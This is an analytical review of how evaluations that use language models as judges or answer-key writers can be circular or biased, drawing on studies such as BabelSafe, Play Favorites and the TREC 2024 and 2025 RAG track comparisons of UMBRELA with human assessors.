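Naser and colleagues give four reasons to think circularity does little harm to ERI. One is that errors in the references affect all models equally and so do not distort the ranking. In the example, however, the same ten wrong answers raise A's score by 6 points and lower B's by 9. The argument works only if all the models repeat the reference's errors about equally often.

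Some of the models that wrote, took and graded the test may well have training data in common, because OpenAI supplied a model for each role. GPT-5 Mini wrote the references, GPT-5 took the test and GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the judges. This casts doubt on the claim that the models in the three roles share no training pipeline.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the audit of image questions mentioned earlier, examined answers from GPT-5 nano and two open models from other developers. When two models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time. This rate probably overstates the problem, because two models that correctly reject a wrong key also look as if they share an error. For 134 of the 1,500 questions, all the readable answers agreed on the same option, which differed from the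 key, and some of those keys may be wrong.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), a pilot study, compares labels from language models with labels from people. Several systems proposed research questions based on astronomy papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read summaries of later papers and chose one of four outcomes for each question, from "answered" to "not addressed". Five language models and two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, labelled the same 90 questions.

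| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, while the two human raters agreed on fewer than half. If either model had written the answer key, the other would have scored 74% against it.

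This does not show that the models were wrong, since there was no independent answer to compare their labels with. Mao concludes that the definitions of the four outcomes are too open to interpretation. The models may have interpreted them in the same way, perhaps by relying on the label names. When GPT-4.1 repeated the task unchanged, its agreement with its earlier labels had a kappa above 0.9, but this fell to 0.57 when Mao replaced the names with neutral codes and kept the definitions. Two models that have learned similar associations with a word like "answered" could agree without either applying the definition carefully.

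### Whether strong models expose a wrong reference

Naser and colleagues base their other two arguments on the three strongest models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. They reason that if a reference were wrong, at least one of these models would give a different answer and the judges would give it a lower score. All three models scored 4 or more on 68.8% of the questions, which Naser and colleagues take as evidence that those references are sound. The models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions, and Naser and colleagues call this figure an upper bound on systematic errors in the references.

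These two tests leave a wide range of possible error rates for the references. The first test does not confirm the references for the other 31.2% of questions, because at least one strong model scored below 4 on each. The 1.7% covers only questions on which the strong models did badly together, so it does not include wrong references whose errors those models share.

The example with models A and B shows how far such a bound can fall below the true error rate. Suppose the evaluator flags every question on which both models disagree with the key. Model A disagrees with only two of the ten wrong keys, so the rule misses the other eight. It may also flag up to four questions with a correct key, if both models get them wrong. The rule therefore flags between 2% and 6% of the questions, although 10% of the keys are wrong. Unanimous disagreement also missed most of the known wrong keys in the MMLU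 study.

Naser and colleagues also looked for questions on which small models outscored the strong ones. They regard this pattern as the clearest sign that the small models are repeating a false reference answer, and they found it in fewer than 0.1% of questions. But the most obvious candidate for repeating GPT-5 Mini's errors is GPT-5, and this test would miss that because GPT-5 is one of the strong models.

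### Judges that disregard the reference

These tests also rely on judges marking down a correct answer when the reference is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that many judges do not. They replaced the references for questions from four datasets with wrong ones. When the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, a random swap used Joyce John II, an unrelated person from elsewhere in the dataset, and a plausible swap used another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

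Each judge then graded two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the new reference. Its task was to accept the answer that agreed with the reference it was given, whether or not that answer was true. The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges did this correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | After a random swap | Original reference | After a plausible swap |
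|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o was right about half the time, as a judge that rejected both answers would be. Llama scored below 50%, so it must sometimes have accepted the original answer even though the reference now contradicted it.

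The judges were relying on their own answers to the questions. When Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that matched the judge's own wrong answer, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The drop was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, presumably because the judges were more confident about the unchanging facts.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference cut its accuracy loss on random swaps in SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. Using a newer model helped much more, as GPT-5 barely lost accuracy on any of the four datasets. Random swaps are an extreme test, since few real answer keys name an unrelated person.

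When a model wrote the key, a judge that ignores it can make the score more or less accurate. If the judge's own answer is right and the key is wrong, ignoring the key gives the right verdict. It also hides the error from an audit like Naser and colleagues', because the correct answer still gets a high score. If the judge's answer is wrong and the key is right, the judge rejects a correct answer. If both make the same mistake, the judge's answer matches the key and the error enters the score.

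*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compares human-written and model-written references. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, and LLM judges graded the same responses. The judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. Good references helped so much that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human labels more closely when given human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A reference is most useful when it supplies knowledge the judge lacks, which a reference written by the judge itself does not do.

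### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also favour a model for reasons unrelated to the key. This is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply have written better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people rated each answer on the same qualities. The researchers modelled the score that judge $j$ gives an answer as

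$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the average human rating. The terms $\delta_j$ and $\beta_j$ allow for a judge that is stricter than people or less sensitive to quality, and $\eta_d$ allows for differences between the qualities rated. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The self-bias $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over equally good ones, and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus it gives answers from other models in the same family. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

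GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Human raters could undervalue something that GPT models do well, which would look like self-bias in this analysis. To check for this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from judges in another model family, and the pattern stayed much the same. This check could still fail if judges from different families share a preference that people don't have.

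The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An equivalent bonus on ERI's five-point scale would be about 0.1 points. Only one of ERI's three judges came from OpenAI, so averaging their scores would cut GPT-5's bonus to about 0.03, far less than its 0.17-point lead. Naser and colleagues also report that the ranking was stable whichever judge they used. A biased judge is therefore unlikely to explain the lead. However, averaging would not remove any bias introduced by the references, because all three judges compared the answers with the same text by GPT-5 Mini.

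### BabelSafe: five models vote on each label

A benchmark builder can also mix model families when creating the labels. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of guardrail models, which screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and policy documents on AI, such as the EU AI Act. Language models then wrote, in 13 language settings, requests and responses that broke or followed the rules.

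Five models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) read each text with its rule and labelled it safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four models labelled it safe or at least four labelled it unsafe. The finished benchmark has about 51,000 texts, 20,000 of them for testing.

How much such a vote improves the labels depends on whether the voters make different mistakes. Say each model is wrong on 10% of texts and always answers safe or unsafe. If the errors are independent, four or more models will agree on the wrong label with probability

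$$5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0005$$

Suppose five models each choose between two labels for every item, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a label is stored only when at least four of them agree. If their errors are independent, at least four will agree on the right label about 92% of the time, and only about one stored label in 2,000 will be wrong. If half of each model's errors are ones that all five make together, about 5% of the stored labels will be wrong, a hundred times as many, even though the vote will look just as convincing.

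To check the labels, Zhao and colleagues had people read a sample of 1,040 texts and decide whether each broke its rule. Ten people judged each text, and 81.6% of their individual judgements matched the stored label.

| Type of text | Judgements that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Basic requests | 88.1% |
| Requests disguised as routine professional work, and safe variants | 82.8% |
| Disguised requests with an added attack on the guardrail | 82.8% |
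| Responses | 72.6% |

This doesn't mean that 18.4% of the labels are wrong, because people also disagree with one another. The majority vote, which the paper reports for responses, is more informative. Most of the ten people chose the stored label on 82.7% of the 260 sampled responses. If people had been equally likely to reject the label on every response, a majority would have matched it on about 89%. The rejections must therefore have clustered on particular responses, as they would if some labels were wrong or some rules unclear.

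The human majority may not always be right either. The annotators were not required to have legal training, and Zhao and colleagues wrote the responses to fall close to the limits of the rules, so the models may have applied some rules more accurately than the annotators did.

Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guardrail model, BabelGuard-7B, on the benchmark's training portion, which the same five models labeled. Any systematic error it learns from those labels will be marked correct on the test. On the disguised requests and their safe variants, its F1 score was 0.90, compared with 0.34 for PolyGuard-Qwen, an earlier guardrail. Shared label errors are probably a minor cause of that gap. BabelGuard had trained on similar texts and, unlike PolyGuard-Qwen, was given the relevant rule during the test.

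Results on other benchmarks give a better idea of BabelGuard's general ability. On the four with no counterpart in its training data, it averaged 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best rival.

### People who review a model's labels

If the vote of five models isn't enough, people can check the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggestions first affects the labels people choose. Crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and Covid-19, using 20 labels such as "getting back to normal". Five workers read each excerpt, and the researchers kept a label if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

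The researchers then scored each model's own labels against the different references. The models' outputs stayed the same throughout.

| Reference | GPT-4's F1 score | Llama's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| People working unaided | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who had seen that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's labels | – | 0.62 |

Showing workers the suggestions raised each model's score by more than 0.3. It also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which community members based their decisions on data, but workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

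The workers who saw suggestions still paid attention to the task. They took at least as long as the unaided group and did about as well on questions that tested their understanding of the task. They also felt more confident. Some suggestions may have pointed out labels that the unaided workers missed, so part of the rise may reflect a better reference. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels that Llama helped produce would give some idea of how large that part is, because GPT-4 did not directly influence those labels.

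The bottom row of the table shows that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's considerably better than they matched those of unaided people. This is further evidence that models from different companies interpret a task similarly.

Whether reviewers judge independently therefore matters as much as whether there are reviewers at all. BabelSafe's annotators received the text and the rule and decided for themselves, so their 81.6% agreement is more meaningful than a higher figure from people asked to approve the models' labels. Schroeder and colleagues studied crowd workers on a subjective task, and experts might be better at resisting bad suggestions. However, expert reviewers seem to have missed most of the errors in the 2024 review of FrontierMath, which is some reason for caution.

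### Mixed families or human review

Mixing model families takes little effort and dilutes the preferences of any one family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend it when no human ratings are available. ERI could mix families for its references as well as its judges, by having a Claude or DeepSeek model answer a sample of the questions again. If GPT-5 still led when scored against those references, its lead would probably not be due to errors it shares with GPT-5 Mini. The comparison would still miss errors that all the families make.

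People can find such errors if they work without seeing the model's answer. Suppose engineers independently answered 200 random ERI questions and then resolved any disagreements with the references. If 10% of the references were wrong, the engineers would find about 20 errors and could estimate the error rate to within about four points. They could also check which models had repeated each error. Twenty errors would easily show a difference as large as the one between models A and B, but not a small one. Evaluators can also use a human-checked sample to correct the scores.

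Human labels can serve as a standard for models only if people can agree on the answers. In Mao's study, the two human raters agreed so little that neither could serve as that standard. Mao recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge, human or model, against a set of labels. The astronomy questions would need clearer definitions before more raters were added.

Engineering has an advantage here because some of its answers are written down in codes and standards. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the references against these documents. They acknowledge that some of the current answers may rely on superseded rules. A mix of model families is less likely to catch this kind of error than any other, because models from every company may have learned the old edition of a building code. An engineer can look up the new edition.

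## TREC: search results judged by a language model

In 2024 the organisers of a search competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) had people and a language model judge the same search results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC every year since the early 1990s. Researchers who compared the two sets of judgments largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whether the model could replace the human judges.

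### How TREC ranks search systems

TREC gives every team the same documents and the same search requests, called topics. A team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and the complete set of lists is called a run. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how NIST produces the answer key. NIST merges the top documents from every run into a pool, and a human assessor judges whether each one is relevant to the topic. The collection is too large to read in full, so documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. The work usually takes six trained contractors two to four weeks.

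A formula then turns the judgements into a score. One common formula, nDCG, gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. Suppose that only two passages in the pool are relevant, with grades of 3 and 2, and a system ranks them first and third. The formula divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, adds the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

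$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{3/\log_2 2 + 2/\log_2 4}{3/\log_2 2 + 2/\log_2 3} = \frac{4}{4.26} \approx 0.94$$

If the assessor had also given the second-ranked passage a 2, the same list would score a perfect 1. TREC ranks the runs by their average score over all topics.

### UMBRELA joins the assessors

The 2024 competition covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. It had 301 topics (queries from Bing searches), far more than NIST's assessors could judge. The organisers therefore used UMBRELA (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft had developed for Bing. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage against a query from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (dedicated to the query, with at least part of an answer).

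*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of dividing the work. The study ranked 77 runs from 19 teams by their nDCG scores for the top 20 passages, first with each set of human labels and then with UMBRELA's labels for the same topics. The table gives the agreement between the two rankings.

| Procedure | What the assessors saw | Topics | Agreement, scores averaged over topics | Agreement, average for single topics |
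|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Every passage in the pool | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtering | Passages that UMBRELA graded above 0, without the grades | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Post-editing | The same kind of selection, with the grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |
| Fully automatic | Nothing | 301 | – | – |

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of runs:

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \text{share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order}$$

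A tau of 0.890 means that people and UMBRELA disagreed about which run was better in only 5.5% of pairs. On single topics, they disagreed in about 22% of pairs. As with the chatbot votes, averaging cancels out many of the disagreements.

Agreement on individual passages was much lower. UMBRELA was more lenient, grading about 68% of the passages above 0, compared with 48% for the assessors. Of the roughly 890 passages that UMBRELA gave the top grade, the assessors gave 263 the top grade and 384 the next grade down.

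Some of the disagreements came from inferences that only UMBRELA or only the assessor made. For a topic about the changes that Marius made in Rome, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage that described him in a series of clues without naming him, while the assessor marked it irrelevant. For another topic, about why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, which seems to have been a mistake.

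Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for ranking runs, and that combining human work with UMBRELA's brought no obvious benefit. The second conclusion is weaker, because each procedure covered different topics. Single-topic agreement was higher after post-editing, but this doesn't show that the post-edited labels were better, since assessors who saw UMBRELA's grades may have kept them. The study also lacked a second human assessor for the same topics, and two people might have ranked the runs no more similarly than UMBRELA and one person did.

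### Why a high correlation can hide errors at the top

The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, but the best 20 form only 190 of them. A judge that ordered the best 20 at random and every other pair correctly would reverse about 95 pairs and still have a tau of about 0.94. Weak runs are easy to tell from strong ones, so including them raises the correlation without showing that the judge can identify the best system.

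Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found that UMBRELA's ranking in the 2024 results was least reliable for the best runs. Among the 20 runs that people rated highest, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA reversed about a quarter of the pairs. The run that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under the human assessments. This matters because a researcher with a new search method usually wants to show that it beats the best existing ones.

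Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, because the best runs had similar scores and the comparison used only 27 topics. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge this but point out that anyone proposing to replace human assessors has to show that the replacement works.

### Systems that contain their own judge

Soboroff argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since a search engine also has to predict which documents are relevant. Anyone who trusts a model to judge documents could use that model inside the search engine. A team from the University of Waterloo did this in the 2024 track to expose this weakness. For one run, it pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt. It then ranked the best ones by comparing them in pairs. The run placed fifth under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under those of the human assessors.

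A built-in judge can also improve a system. The same team reordered the organisers' baseline run using a language model's grades. The run rose from ninth to fourth place in the human assessors' ranking and from seventh to third in UMBRELA's. The team could not have told from UMBRELA's ranking which of its two runs had really improved.

To see what would happen if everyone adopted this method, Clarke and Dietz reordered every run by UMBRELA's official grades. They then scored the reordered runs once with the human labels and once with UMBRELA's.

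| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

This is an extreme case of circularity. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests they had almost no room to improve. With the human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

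The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the changes in ranking. Reordering every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, and any judge would struggle to order twelve runs that differ by 0.04 or less. The −0.40 comes from only ten pairs, seven of which the two rankings ordered differently. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before the reordering.

### Whether a judge can recognise a better system

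Soboroff's main objection is that errors in an answer key limit how high scores can go. Soboroff expects newer models to score worse than the old model that wrote the key, because their answers will differ from the key where the key is wrong.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that on yes-or-no tasks, if several systems are right on every item the judge gets right, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a model judges whether 100 documents are relevant and gets 80 right. Two newer systems get the same 80 right and also correct some of the judge's mistakes. The judge counts each correction as an error, so it gives the lower score to the system that corrects more.

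| | Same 80 documents | Judge's 20 mistakes | True accuracy | Score with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 right | 5 right, 15 wrong | 85% | 95% |
| System B | 80 right | 15 right, 5 wrong | 95% | 85% |

A system loses a point for each of the judge's mistakes that it corrects, so the better system ranks last. As in the earlier example of a model-written answer key, this reversal depends on other systems sharing the judge's errors. Soboroff's prediction is therefore most plausible when the new systems contain the judge or a closely related model.

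Soboroff says that a human answer key also has a ceiling, and people make mistakes too. But search engines exist to serve people, so human judgement is at least the right target. He would accept a model as a judge if it knew more than the systems under test, for example because it had trained on human judgements for the same topics. He also co-authored the comparison that endorsed UMBRELA.

The dispute is older than UMBRELA. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which Clarke and Dietz co-wrote, warned about circularity even though it reported a tau of 0.86 between human and GPT-3.5 labels. It suggested that a judge might be too expensive to use as a search engine, but cost is no longer a barrier when a system uses the judge only to reorder a few documents, as the Waterloo team did.

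### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, include both Clarke and Nick Craswell, a co-author of the 2024 comparison. They accept model judgements if researchers have recently checked them against people and can show that the judge did not influence the systems under test. They suggest several precautions:

- Organisers can keep the judging model and its prompt secret, or reserve a model for judging only.
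- Several models can vote, leaving out any that are related to the system under test.
- Organisers can plant wrong labels among the model's suggestions to test whether human reviewers are paying attention.

Other studies also found stable rankings but unstable details. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of model labels for one TREC dataset. Many of them ranked the systems consistently, but some judges were much more generous than others. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), earlier work on Portuguese collections found that human and model labels ranked systems similarly when scored by nDCG, but not when scored by the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

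The RAG track's organisers kept both human and model judgements in 2025, when the topics had grown to several sentences each. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that assessors judged 22 of the 105 topics and that five models judged them as well. The human and model rankings of the 46 runs again agreed closely. The assessors and the models both worked from a list of subtopics that GPT-4.1 had drafted and people had edited, which may have brought their judgements closer together.

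In the published scores, people and models ranked the same run first and the same ten runs in the top ten, but they disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten. That gives a tau of 0.51, the same as for the top 20 a year earlier. The runs that people ranked third to ninth scored within about 0.025 of one another, so many of these reversals may not matter.

Search systems have started to include judges, as Clarke and Dietz predicted. The full title of *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in the next year's track, lists "Ensemble Judging" among its methods.

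### People label a sample, and the model labels everything

An evaluator can use a model's labels without trusting them. People label a small random sample, the model labels everything, and the sample shows how far off the model is on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. If $s$ is a human label and $\tilde{s}$ the model's label for the same item, the estimate is

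$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels over $N$ items. The second is the average of the human label minus the model label on a separate random sample of $n$ items. Suppose the model accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People and the model both label another 400, and the model wrongly accepts 28 and wrongly rejects 8. The average difference is (8 − 28)/400 = −0.05, so the corrected score is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

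This works even if the judge favours the system under test, because the bias will show up in the sample. But the evaluator must calculate a separate correction for each system. A correction from ordinary runs would be far too small for the reordered runs, whose scores UMBRELA inflated by about 0.25.

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the human and model labels vary, and on how much they differ from item to item:

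$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

With many model labels, the first part is close to zero. The confidence interval is then narrower than with the human labels alone if the differences $s - \tilde{s}$ vary less than the human labels do. The table compares the judge from the example with a less accurate judge with the same average bias.

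| | Judge from the example | Less accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances, out of 400 | 28 | 66 |
| Wrong rejections, out of 400 | 8 | 46 |
| Corrected score | 65% | 65% |
| 95% interval, human labels alone | ±4.7 points | ±4.7 points |
| 95% interval, with the judge | ±3.0 points | ±5.2 points |

Using the less accurate judge makes the estimate worse than using human labels alone. Evaluators can prevent this by taking a weighted average of the corrected score and the score from human labels alone, with less weight on the corrected score if the judge is poor. More labels from the first judge would hardly improve its estimate, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ±2.9 points.

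*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot reveal whether it prefers an answer for its quality or its presentation, so some human labels are essential. In tests of fifteen judges, cheap models strongly favoured longer answers but the most capable ones did not, so evaluators need to check each judge separately.

### At most twice the human labels

In the example, 400 human labels with the judge are as informative as about 950 without it, because the judge is much better at its task than the model it is judging. The judge agrees with people on 91% of the answers, while the model answers 65% of the questions correctly.

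Dorner and colleagues studied the case where the judge has no such advantage. They assume that every label is right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model under test is correct. They prove that under these assumptions no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels, however many labels the judge provides.

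Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the model's answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model, and the judge's usefulness depends on which kind of mistakes these are.

| The judge's mistakes, as a share of all answers | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong rejections | 180 |
| 5% wrong rejections and 5% wrong acceptances | 125 |
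| 10% wrong acceptances | 100 |

The judge in the last row accepts every answer. It agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge will save human work.

In practice, too, judges reduced the need for human labels only modestly. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge almost never helped as much as doubling the number of human labels. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

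The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task, such as when the judge can compare an answer with a reliable reference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of human labels can be as useful as one up to four times its size. Relevance judgments don't benefit from this looser limit if Soboroff is right that judging relevance is the same task as searching.

TREC would also have to choose topics at random, because the correction needs a random sample. NIST lets its assessors pick the topics that interest them, and a model may do better or worse on those. The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores, so it does not apply directly to nDCG. But if a similar limit holds for search, UMBRELA's labels for all 301 topics were worth no more than human judgments on another 27.
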